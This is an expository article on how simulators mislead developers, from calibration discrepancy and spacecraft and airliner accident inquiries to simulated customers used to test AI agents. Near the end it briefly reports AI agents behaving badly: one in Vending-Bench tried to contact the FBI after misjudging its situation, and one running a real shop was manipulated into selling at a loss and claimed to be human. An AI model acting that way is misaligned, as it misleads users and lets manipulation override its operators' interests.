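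For an engineer who knows this much, adding friction to the simulator is often the best solution. But the direction of an effect is easier to know than its equation, and the statistical method can use that partial knowledge. It helps much less with a mechanism that nobody suspects.

### A heart-cell simulator that passed validation

A simulator can also pass validation and then fail in its intended use. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (Lei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with two published models of the electrical activity of a human heart cell. One model stood in for the real cell, so the researchers knew the truth exactly. The other served as the simulator, and they fitted it to the first model's output by adjusting eight parameters, each controlling the strength of an electrical current. Both models contained the same currents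 but described five of them differently.

The researchers calibrated the simulator on five beats at one beat per second, and the fit was excellent. They then validated it at two beats per second, a common test for such models, and its predictions were again very accurate. They intended to use it to predict the effect of a drug that blocks 75% of a certain potassium current. The drug made each electrical pulse slightly longer in the stand-in cell, but the simulator predicted that the cell would never return to its resting voltage.

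The usual estimate of uncertainty did not reveal the error. The researchers drew 200 sets of parameters from the plausible range from the calibration, and all 200 gave almost the same wrong prediction. When they fitted the stand-in model to its own data, they recovered the right parameters and predicted the drug's effect correctly. The data therefore contained enough information, and the error came from the simulator's equations.

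Calibration left a clue to the failure by pushing two parameters to the lowest values allowed, a tenth of the originals. One of these controlled a second potassium current that also helps the cell return to rest. The model probably failed because the first potassium current compensated for the weakened second one during ordinary beats, at either heart rate, and too little current remained when the drug blocked the first. Doubling the heart rate was a new condition, but it did not test this compensation.

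Lei and colleagues also tried keeping every parameter set that matched the calibration data reasonably well, not just the best match, and found 1,079. The sets' predictions of the drug's effect varied widely and included the true effect, but only 70 sets predicted it well, and the researchers could not have identified those 70 without further experiments. The wide spread is still useful because a developer can see from it that the calibration data are not enough to determine the drug's effect.

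A discrepancy model can also improve the fit to calibration data while making predictions worse. In a second experiment, the researchers fitted a simplified model of a single type of ion channel to data from a more complex model. They applied a varying voltage, recorded the current, and compared several ways of handling the discrepancy. Treating it as a function of time gave the lowest typical error on the calibration data, reducing it from 39.4 to 25.7. On a new voltage pattern, the same correction gave the highest error, increasing it from 68.1 to 109.4, because it repeated errors from particular moments in the old experiment.

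A correction based on the voltage and the number of open channels did better, but its error of 76.6 on the new pattern was still worse than with no correction. For a different simplified model, the same correction gave the best average predictions. No method worked best throughout, and all of them understated the uncertainty in their predictions in some parts of the tests.

### Two newer approaches to prediction outside the data

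*Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of relating the discrepancy to a system's internal state. The method predicts a simulator's error from quantities the simulator calculates on the way to its final output. In a braking simulator, one such quantity might be brake temperature. A long descent at low speed and a sudden stop at high speed are very different conditions, but if both heat the brakes to the same temperature, errors measured in one may help correct the simulator's predictions for the other.

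The method first tests each of the simulator's internal quantities alone and keeps those that significantly reduce the prediction error. It then tries combinations of these and stops when adding more no longer helps much. It also limits the size of the correction, so that the correction does not account for effects the simulator should explain. The method predicted the binding energies of atomic nuclei better than the approaches the researchers compared it with. The researchers warn, however, that predictions can still deteriorate when the internal quantities go outside the range of the data. The method also works only if the simulator contains a useful quantity, and a simulator that omits brake heating has no brake temperature for the correction to use.

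In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) instead try to recover the true physical parameters, hoping this will keep the simulator accurate further from the data. They extend the 2022 method to cases where the error does not change in proportion to the parameters. They report that the extended method accurately predicted how mirrors for chip-making machines respond to temperatures far above those in the calibration data, and clearly outperformed existing methods.

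This is encouraging evidence that prediction outside the data is sometimes possible, but the new method still requires engineers to specify in advance the average structural error over chosen ranges. If a missing mechanism makes that assumption wrong, the recovered parameters can be wrong too. Even recovering the true parameters would not add the missing mechanism to the simulator. At an effort of 10, the simple machine's simulator is less accurate with the true *θ* than with the fitted one.

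*A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014), citing Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, states that successful extrapolation requires clear definitions of both the parameters and the discrepancy between simulator and reality, and accurate prior information about both. A developer worried about an unknown failure mode rarely has that information about the discrepancy.

### Where to collect validation data

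Lei and colleagues recommend validation data that are far from the calibration data and as close as possible to the context of use. Data close to the calibration conditions mostly repeat a test the simulator has already passed. Suppose the simple machine's developer calibrates on efforts from 0 to 4 and validates at 3.5. The prediction there is 2% too high, which would probably pass, but at the proposed setting of 8.8 it is 25% too high. The heart-cell study shows that distance from the calibration data is not enough, because a new condition may not involve the important mechanism.

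Choosing settings by optimisation makes this advice harder to follow. Engineers usually calibrate on slow, safe tests, but the search often leads to high speeds or heavy loads, where they have few measurements. When a test at the proposed setting would be too dangerous, a developer can move towards it in steps, checking at each one whether the simulator's error grows. In the simple machine, the error grows from 4% at an effort of 4 to 13% at 6, which is a good reason to stop relying on the simulator before reaching 8.8.

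The discrepancy only has to be small enough for the decision. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* reports a discrepancy of about 7% in a simulator that predicts the pressure drop across a bed of particles suspended in gas, and treats it as negligible for practical purposes. The delivery robot that stopped in 2.92 m in simulation had only 8 cm to spare, so a 7% error would have made it hit the obstacle.

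A developer can sometimes find a good setting without identifying the missing mechanism. If the simple machine's developer measures its output at 8.8 and refits *θ* to that measurement alone, *θ* becomes 0.45 and the simulator recommends an effort of 11.1. The real machine then produces 4.6 units, and further rounds bring the setting closer to 12.5. The parameter no longer represents the machine's efficiency, but its predictions improve near the setting that matters.

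This works because friction affects every run and changes gradually with effort. The delivery robot's rare camera dropout does neither. Twenty calibration stops would probably not include a dropout, in which case neither the fitted parameters nor a discrepancy model could reflect it. If one occurred, engineers might mistake the unusually long stop for a bad measurement. Wilkinson and Lanyon describe calibration methods designed to keep occasional outliers from distorting the fit. Such a method would give the long stop little weight, even though that stop would be the only evidence of the failure in the data.

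## Cases in which a setting passed simulation and failed in use

Published inquiries into accidents involving two spacecraft and an airliner compared what each system did with what its developers had simulated. In each case, the simulator tests had left out something important. All three systems were automated but did not use machine learning. They are useful examples because the inquiries explained how each failure happened.

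### Schiaparelli's parachute and motion sensor

Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars to prepare for a later mission, crashed on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) sets out the findings of the inquiry board, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's inspector general.

The setting that failed was a rule in the guidance software. The software calculated which way the lander was pointing by adding up a motion sensor's measurements of how fast it was turning. When the lander turned faster than the sensor could measure, the sensor set a "saturation flag". Under the rule, the software did this calculation as if the lander were turning at the highest rate the sensor could measure for as long as the flag was set.

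This rule does little harm if the flag clears quickly, and the engineers believed it lasted 15 milliseconds. But nobody recorded the flag's duration when the project accepted the sensor, and nobody tested the sensor at saturation after delivery.

Engineers checked the whole landing in a simulator that combined models of the atmosphere, the parachute, the sensors, the radar and the thrusters. They ran it many times with randomly varied parameters and used the results to set safety margins. Tolker-Nielsen calls this approach state of the art and says NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also uses it.

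The simulator left out two effects that can occur when a parachute opens at supersonic speed. The canopy can repeatedly spread and shrink, which varies its pull on the lander, and it can swing sideways. The expected turning rates therefore stayed below the sensor's limit, and engineers did not prepare for saturation. Their mistake about the flag was unlikely to show up in simulation, because the flag matters only when the sensor saturates.

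A test bench with real hardware didn't reveal the problem either. Its parachute model had the same omission, and engineers had no way to feed simulated motion into the real sensor. They used the sensor only to check electrical connections and polarity, which couldn't reveal faults in how it measured motion.

On Mars, the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound. The lander began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second, and the sensor saturated. The lander's real turns largely cancelled out, but the software kept adding a steady turn in one direction. The calculated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

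This error is roughly the maximum measurable rate multiplied by the time the flag stays set. At an illustrative rate of 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would add only about 2 degrees, while an error of 165 degrees would take 1.1 seconds. Tolker-Nielsen does not give the flag's actual duration, but the headline of an early news story, *European Mars Lander Crash Caused by 1-Second Glitch*, gives a similar figure.

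The software then used the calculated direction to convert radar distances into altitudes, multiplying each distance by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. If the beam points straight down and measures 4 km, an error of 2 degrees in the calculated direction makes the altitude 2 or 3 m too low. An error of 165 degrees gives an altitude of −3.9 km, which is below the ground.

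The software compared the radar's measurements with the motion sensor's, and they differed for more than 5 seconds. But the engineers had planned only for differences caused by a faulty radar. Since the lander could not land without radar, the software kept using the radar distances and combined them with an incorrect estimate of the lander's orientation. This produced a negative altitude, so the software released the parachute early and ran the braking thrusters for only 3 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

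The board named four root causes:

- The parachute model was not cautious enough.
- The flag lasted too long, and the software handled saturation badly.
- Engineers did too little to make the design robust and able to recover from faults.
- The project managed its subcontractors and its acceptance of hardware poorly.

ESA's software specialists found that the flight software had done what its specification required. But the board listed a lack of rigorous verification, including testing of failures and anomalies, among the weaknesses that led to the crash.

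NASA engineers already knew that parachutes could behave this way. When they simulated Schiaparelli's parachute in their more detailed model, a significant number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit. Wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights also showed evidence of this risk, and the board concluded that the mission's engineers should have expected saturation.

More physical testing would have helped only if it had opened the parachute well above the speed of sound, where the violent forces become severe. The board found that a high-altitude drop test the project had cancelled would not have revealed the problem, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

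A crude model might have been enough to expose the weakness. For the next mission, the board recommended stress tests that apply a simple oscillating force, varied in size and direction, to the line between parachute and lander. Like the random joint forces that Cha and colleagues used to train walking robots, such a force can expose a weak design without an accurate model of what causes the force, but engineers still have to suspect that the parachute might pull unevenly.

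### Hakuto-R's altitude filter

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, in April 2023. This account relies on the company's own analysis, published a month later (ispace, 2023), rather than an outside investigation.

The lander kept a running estimate of its altitude and compared it with the altitude its sensor measured. If the two differed by too much, a filter rejected the measurement to keep the lander stable in case the sensor had failed. The setting was the largest difference the filter would accept.

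A low limit on how far a sensor reading may differ from the estimate catches more sensor faults, but it also rejects more true readings over rough ground. Simulations with faulty sensors and gentle terrain show only the benefit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that true readings in simulation never differ from the estimate by more than 200 m. A limit of 500 m then seems generous, but it would reject a true reading that differed from the estimate by 3 km because of a cliff.

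On its way to the landing site, the lander flew over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater, and the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta's *Moon Monday #129* identifies the crater as Atlas and reports that the laser rangefinder's reading was correct. The filter rejected the reading, and the software ignored the sensor from then on.

By the scheduled landing time, the lander had slowed to less than 1 m/s. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

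ispace had run numerous landing simulations. But it changed the landing site after completing its critical design review, at which engineers approve a detailed design, in February 2021. The simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. According to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*, the team had decided that Atlas would be a more interesting destination.

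ispace does not state whether its simulator could represent such a cliff. If it could, a single simulated flight along the new route would probably have exposed the problem. If it couldn't, engineers would first have had to add the terrain. The rim itself was no secret, since orbiting spacecraft had already mapped it.

On both landers, an instrument was measuring correctly but an estimate was wrong, and the software followed a rule designed for a broken instrument. Engineers who simulate only broken instruments can't find out what such a rule does when the instrument works and the estimate is wrong.

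### The alerts missing from the 737 MAX tests

The Boeing 737 MAX passenger jet has larger engines than its predecessor. In some conditions, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

The setting in this case was the set of rules by which MCAS moved the aircraft's stabiliser. As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS moved the stabiliser when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted, and either of two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold. These sensors measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again 5 seconds later.

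The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reviews how Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. The board based its safety recommendations on preliminary accident data and issued them while other countries were still investigating the crashes.

Boeing had tested unintended MCAS activation with pilots in an engineering flight simulator. The simulator moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. Pilots could see the stabiliser's control wheel turning and the nose dropping, and they had to apply more force to the control column.

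Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it. This shortcut is reasonable if pilots respond the same way to every cause. But a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that triggers MCAS also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. Boeing's tests included none of these warnings because they reproduced one effect of the sensor failure rather than the failure itself.

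Boeing also assumed, consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it immediately, and follow the memorised procedure. It classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A hazard's class determines how strict the safety requirements are for equipment, procedures and training.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. During the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes. All 189 people on board died.

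On 10 March 2019, readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. Flight data suggest that the motor was back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

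A different crew faced the same sensor fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They countered MCAS several times, switched the motor off, on, and off again, then landed with it off. MCAS might have passed a simulator test with that crew, even one that included the faulty sensor and all the alerts. A developer needs to test many crews to learn how often pilots respond as expected.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots. Boeing's tests could not have measured this effect. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider every alert that could accompany a failure. Three flights are too few to show how much difference the alerts made, and the NTSB notes that design, training and previous experience also affect how pilots respond.

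In March 2016, during development, Boeing also decided to extend MCAS from medium speeds to low ones, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall with the flaps up. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same classification. But the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not evaluated the combined effect of the alerts, so this evaluation couldn't have revealed the problem either.

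### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's recall of its driving software, which relies on machine learning, is harder to interpret. In December 2025, the driverless taxi company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

Waymo's software already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, some vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on because the software calculated that they were blocking the bus. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

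A later change appears to have introduced this failure, but Waymo does not say in the filing how it tested the release. Its simulator may have been unable to reproduce the interaction, or Waymo may not have run a simulation that would have triggered it.

The explanation may also be incomplete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is investigating whether the software fix worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. At least one later incident involved a human mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

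### Unknown, excluded and introduced mechanisms

Developers may leave a mechanism out of simulator tests because they don't know about it, or they may exclude it deliberately. A mechanism may also become important only after the system or its use changes.

| Case | Missing from the tests | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli's parachute | Canopy spreading, shrinking and swinging | Known to NASA, excluded from ESA's simulator |
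| Schiaparelli's sensor | Real duration of the saturation flag | Unknown to the project, but measurable |
| Hakuto-R | Crater rim on the approach | Introduced by the change of landing site |
| 737 MAX | Stick shaker and other simultaneous alerts | Excluded because the tests did not simulate the sensor failure |

The 737 MAX is the clearest case of deliberate exclusion, because Boeing chose to test the pilots' response separately from the cause. The case of Schiaparelli's parachute is less clear, because Tolker-Nielsen does not establish whether ESA's engineers knew about the canopy's motion and thought it unimportant, or never considered it.

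How to prevent an omission depends on its cause. Boeing could have found the missing alerts by listing all the other effects of a faulty sensor. ESA's project needed to measure the sensor's behaviour at saturation, and a hazard analysis (a systematic search for ways a system can fail) might have prompted this. ispace needed to repeat its simulations on the new route before approving the change.

These remedies are easier to see after an accident. Simulators omit many known effects, such as battery voltage and wear in most robot simulators, and many of these effects probably make no difference to the choice of setting. Before the flight, the canopy's motion would have been one of many omitted effects. ESA's engineers had some warning, because the lander had turned faster than 150 degrees per second in one simulated case, but nobody studied how much faster it might turn in the worst conditions.

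The three accidents also don't show how often simulation misleads developers. Inquiries examine only failures, and in these three the investigators managed to identify the mechanism. Failures that nobody understands are less likely to produce a clear public explanation, which may be why somebody already knew about, or could easily have measured, everything in the table.

Inquiries also do not count the systems that work despite a serious omission in the simulator. Schiaparelli could have been one. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have found the other root causes. The next mission's parachute model was already based on Schiaparelli's.

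## Testing conversational agents on simulated users

Boeing's simulator tests left out the alerts but used real pilots. Developers of conversational agents, programs that talk to customers and act on their requests, often simulate the customers too. One language model plays the customer, and another acts as the agent. The developers use these conversations to choose the agent's instructions, its underlying model, and which actions it may take without asking a person.

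### How tau-bench simulates a customer

Tau-bench, often written τ-bench, is a widely used set of customer-service tests, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each test has four steps:

1. The model playing the customer receives a written instruction with an assigned goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.
2. The simulated customer and the agent take turns writing messages. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and it must follow the company's written policy.
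3. The simulated customer writes a stop signal when its goal has been met, which ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer was supposed to get. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

A later version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), gives the simulated customer's rules in full. The customer must keep talking until the task is complete, reveal information gradually, and never invent facts. It can end the conversation by signaling that the goal is satisfied, that the agent has transferred it to someone else, or that its instructions don't contain enough information to continue, but it has no signal for giving up.

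The database check is fast and needs no human judge, but it can pass an agent for the wrong reason. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline tasks. This can happen when policy forbids what the customer wants, because the database should then stay unchanged. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of tau-bench, reports that even after revisions, some tau-bench tasks are impossible to solve or have no single correct answer.

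### Customers who give up or never wanted the goal

Real customers lose patience, get distracted, and contact companies without having decided to buy anything. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that tau-bench's simulated customers cannot turn down their assigned goal. Under the standard rules, no choice of goal produces a customer who gradually loses interest because the agent asks too many questions, so the simulation omits this mechanism.

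Some developers try to prevent simulated customers from leaving early. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulating users, marks a simulated customer as faulty if it ends the conversation before stating all its goals. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a language model, adjusted the simulated customers' instructions in two parts of τ²-Bench to avoid failures caused by customers ending conversations too soon. These choices are reasonable when the simulated customer leaves by mistake, since the agent should not lose marks for that, but they also remove any penalty for an agent that would have driven a real customer away.

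Other simulators allow more difficult behaviour. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, some simulated callers must refuse a transfer to a person and hang up if the agent offers one. These callers can give up, but only under a condition the developer wrote in advance. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) defines four kinds of uncooperative behaviour and reports that leading agents did significantly worse with uncooperative users, although these users still pursue their assigned goals.

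Simulated customers usually follow their instructions well. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), an extension of tau-bench, two annotators with customer-service expertise checked 194 conversations and found only 4 in which the simulated customer made an error serious enough to make a correct agent fail. This check resembles verification, since it shows that the simulated customer follows its instructions but not that real customers behave that way.

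### What happened when people played the customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment in which 451 people replaced tau-bench's simulated customers. Together, they covered all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the simulators based on general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of conversations. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

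The researchers also scored how closely each simulator resembled people, on an index from 0 to 100. The index averages six scores: communication style, how much information customers give at a time, how they clarify, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and how customers rate the conversation. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

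Simulators differed most from people in communication style. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to supply names, e-mail addresses and order numbers all at once. A developer might therefore remove an instruction that helps the agent find an order when the customer has lost the number, because the instruction showed no benefit in simulation.

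A simulator's index does not show how accurately it predicts the agent's success. GPT-4o scored only 71.2, yet the agent's success rates with it were the closest to those with people among the 16 simulators in the paper's main results. With tasks grouped by difficulty, the rates with GPT-4o and with people differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. The best simulators predicted success rates on assigned tasks almost as well as another group of role-players did.

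Success rates with simulated customers aren't always higher than with real ones, however. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran each of tau-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then selected three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, and had people from four countries play the customer with the same agent.

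On the tasks that the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0%. These errors partly cancelled out in the average across all six difficulty levels, which was 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with US participants.

Chance may explain part of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time will fail five runs in a row about 17% of the time, and a score of zero can only stay the same or rise when people replace the simulated users. But chance does not easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent passed about 68% of all the retail tasks in simulation, so tasks that scored 60% should, if anything, score slightly higher when repeated.

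Because the error can go either way, a developer cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score. The score also depends on which model simulates the customer. With the agent unchanged, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the newer Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who required 70% would reject the agent with the first simulator and accept it with the second.

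An average for all customers can also hide poor results for some of them. In the US, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results were less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first.

Simulated failures may also lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of the failures with people. Most failures with people came from the customer, through problems such as misunderstandings or incomplete requests. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might improve how the agent carries out requests when the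 agent needed better instructions for confirming what the customer meant.

Tau-bench's automatic check of success often differs from people's ratings, and more realistic simulated customers would not fix this. Zhou and colleagues found that participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. People's ratings are not always the better measure, since a customer may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. But a developer who optimises only for the automatic score may choose an agent that customers like less.

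### Customers who were free to say no

Paid participants, like simulated customers, are limited because someone else gives them their goal. A person told to buy a plane ticket does not have to decide whether the ticket is worth the money. Chen therefore distinguishes *communicative fidelity*, how closely simulated customers talk like real ones, from *decision fidelity*, how closely their decisions match those of real customers. A simulator can match customers' tone and still mispredict which of them will lose interest.

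Chen's June 2026 study measured decision fidelity with 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents seeking matches for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. Chen tested 374 of the conversations using a matched-prefix method:

1. Take a real conversation and stop it before one of the customer's replies. Chen did this about 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through.
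2. Give a language model the conversation so far and a profile of the customer, and ask it to write the next reply.
3. Have another language model classify both the real reply and the simulated one as resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding.
4. Compare the classifications, separately for customers who eventually paid and those who did not.

Since both replies follow the same conversation, a difference cannot come from the agent having treated the simulated customer differently.

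| Replies | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Eventual non-buyers: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Eventual buyers: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| All customers, after a sales pitch: considering | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| All customers, after a neutral question: considering | 3.5% | 4.7% |

In one example, a real parent replied "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. However, among customers who ultimately did not buy, the same share of real and simulated replies, 4.3%, showed a customer about to buy.

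Chen also scored each reply from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding). Simulated replies were on average 0.40 points too high for eventual non-buyers but only 0.09 too high for buyers. Telling the simulator that it may be uninterested or impatient reduced the average error for all customers from 0.24 to −0.04, but simulated replies were still 0.10 too high for non-buyers and now 0.19 too low for buyers. Chen concludes that the new instruction moved the error from one group to the other.

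That conclusion may be too harsh, because the simulator is not told which customers will eventually buy. Suppose that, at some point in a conversation, half of all customers reply "busy" and never buy, and the other half ask the price and do buy. A perfect simulator that sees only the conversation so far would reply "busy" half the time, so it would resist less than the real non-buyers and more than the real buyers. The results with the new instruction follow the same pattern, and may largely reflect the simulator's lack of information about what real customers intended to do.

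This objection does not explain why users in the original simulator were too interested on average, or why they considered buying so much more often after a pitch. Neither comparison depends on knowing who eventually paid.

The study has other limits. It covers one service in one country, where parents may refuse politely and indirectly, and it has one author. A language model classified the conversations, and Chen did not check its classifications against human judgements. When a model from a different company classified 150 of the conversations, the difference between buyers and non-buyers was similar, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model. But two models could make the same mistake, such as classifying every short reply as resistance. The method also tests one reply at a time, so it does not show how errors build up over a whole conversation.

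### How the error favours sales pressure

A developer who uses such a simulator to choose a sales agent's instructions is likely to make the agent too pushy. Suppose, with invented values, that each customer who considers buying after a pitch is worth $10 on average, and that each pitch costs the company $6 in complaints and lost goodwill. If 75% of customers consider buying, as in Chen's simulation, a pitch brings in $7.50, for a net gain of $1.50. If only 45% do, as with the real customers, it brings in $4.50, for a net loss of $1.50.

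The setting could also be the number of pitches the agent may make to each customer. If every pitch works equally well, five pitches gain $7.50 per customer in simulation and lose $7.50 in reality. Because the simulator overstates the value of each pitch by $3, a search for the highest simulated score would select the largest number allowed, although the developer should choose zero.

The example treats the 45% as the result of making a pitch, but Chen's data cannot establish that. The real agent chose when to pitch, and it may have waited until customers seemed interested. Pitching at other times could work even less well. Still, the direction of the simulator's error is clear enough to matter. After the agent pressed customers to buy, 18.9% of real replies were resistant, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones, so the simulator understated customers' resistance to pressure and overstated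 its benefit.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Some simulators replace customers with a formula. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well language models run a simulated vending machine for months. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by e-mail and sets prices. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, but customers never write to the agent.

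A program calculates each product's sales once a day. A language model first estimates the product's usual daily sales, its normal price, and how strongly sales respond to price. The program then adjusts the usual sales for the price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random variation. If a drink normally sells 10 cans a day and each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%, a price 20% above normal reduces sales to about 7 cans.

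The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, including the value of unsold stock. One person who tried the task finished with $844. All the models had runs that failed badly. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly treated its orders as delivered, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a similar agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. Willison notes in *Project Vend* that the agent could talk to potential customers on Anthropic's Slack. Anthropic later reported that the shop lost money and that employees had goaded the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

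Vending-Bench had no customers who could talk the agent into lowering a price. Its formula can predict how many people will buy a product at a given price, but changing the formula's numbers cannot add customers who negotiate. If the agent already set sensible prices, an instruction never to sell below cost would therefore make no difference in simulation, but it could have prevented some of the losses in the office shop.

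A limit enforced by the payment software would be safer than an instruction to the agent, because a customer might talk the agent out of following the instruction. To compare the two in simulation, a developer would have to add customers who bargain. According to *AutoVend* (2026), later versions of Vending-Bench extend the simulation to a year and add competing agents. Competition puts pressure on prices, but it doesn't test whether an agent can refuse a persistent customer.

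The two shops were not a controlled comparison, because they used different models and tools, and Anthropic's employees were probably more mischievous than most customers. The simulation also gave some warning of other problems. Its agents sometimes lost track of their situation over long runs, and the real shop's agent once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

### What simulated customers do well

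Simulated customers are much cheaper than human participants. Seshadri and colleagues expected four conversations to take a participant 35 to 40 minutes. At that rate, testing ten versions of an agent's instructions three times on each of tau-bench's 165 tasks would take participants more than 700 hours. A developer can also give every version the same simulated customers and repeat the whole test after each change.

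Simulated users are most useful for finding failures that do not depend on the customer's mood or motives. If an agent cancels the wrong order when a polite simulated customer gives the right order number, the developer has found a real fault. A pass is weaker evidence, since a confused or impatient customer might have exposed a fault that the simulated one did not.

Better simulators have reduced some of the differences. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which giving simulators user profiles brought their results closer to human ratings. But Zhou and colleagues note that such research has mostly involved simple chats, not agents that use tools. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite made predictions more accurate for some of the groups with the largest errors.

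Making a simulated customer more realistic in one behaviour can make it less realistic in others. Zhou and colleagues wrote a more realistic customer description based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the simulator's overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its average error in predicting the agent's success rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

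Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For a sales agent, those people would also need to be free not to buy.

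## Replaying real conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

A company whose model already has users can take the messages they sent and have a new model write the next reply, instead of simulating users. Chen's study of sales conversations used the same method to test a simulated customer, whereas here the user's words are real and only the model's reply is new.

OpenAI replays real conversations using a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release, a method the company calls *deployment simulation*. The setting being chosen is the model itself, although a developer could compare two sets of instructions the same way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of the method on its GPT-5 series.

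### The five steps

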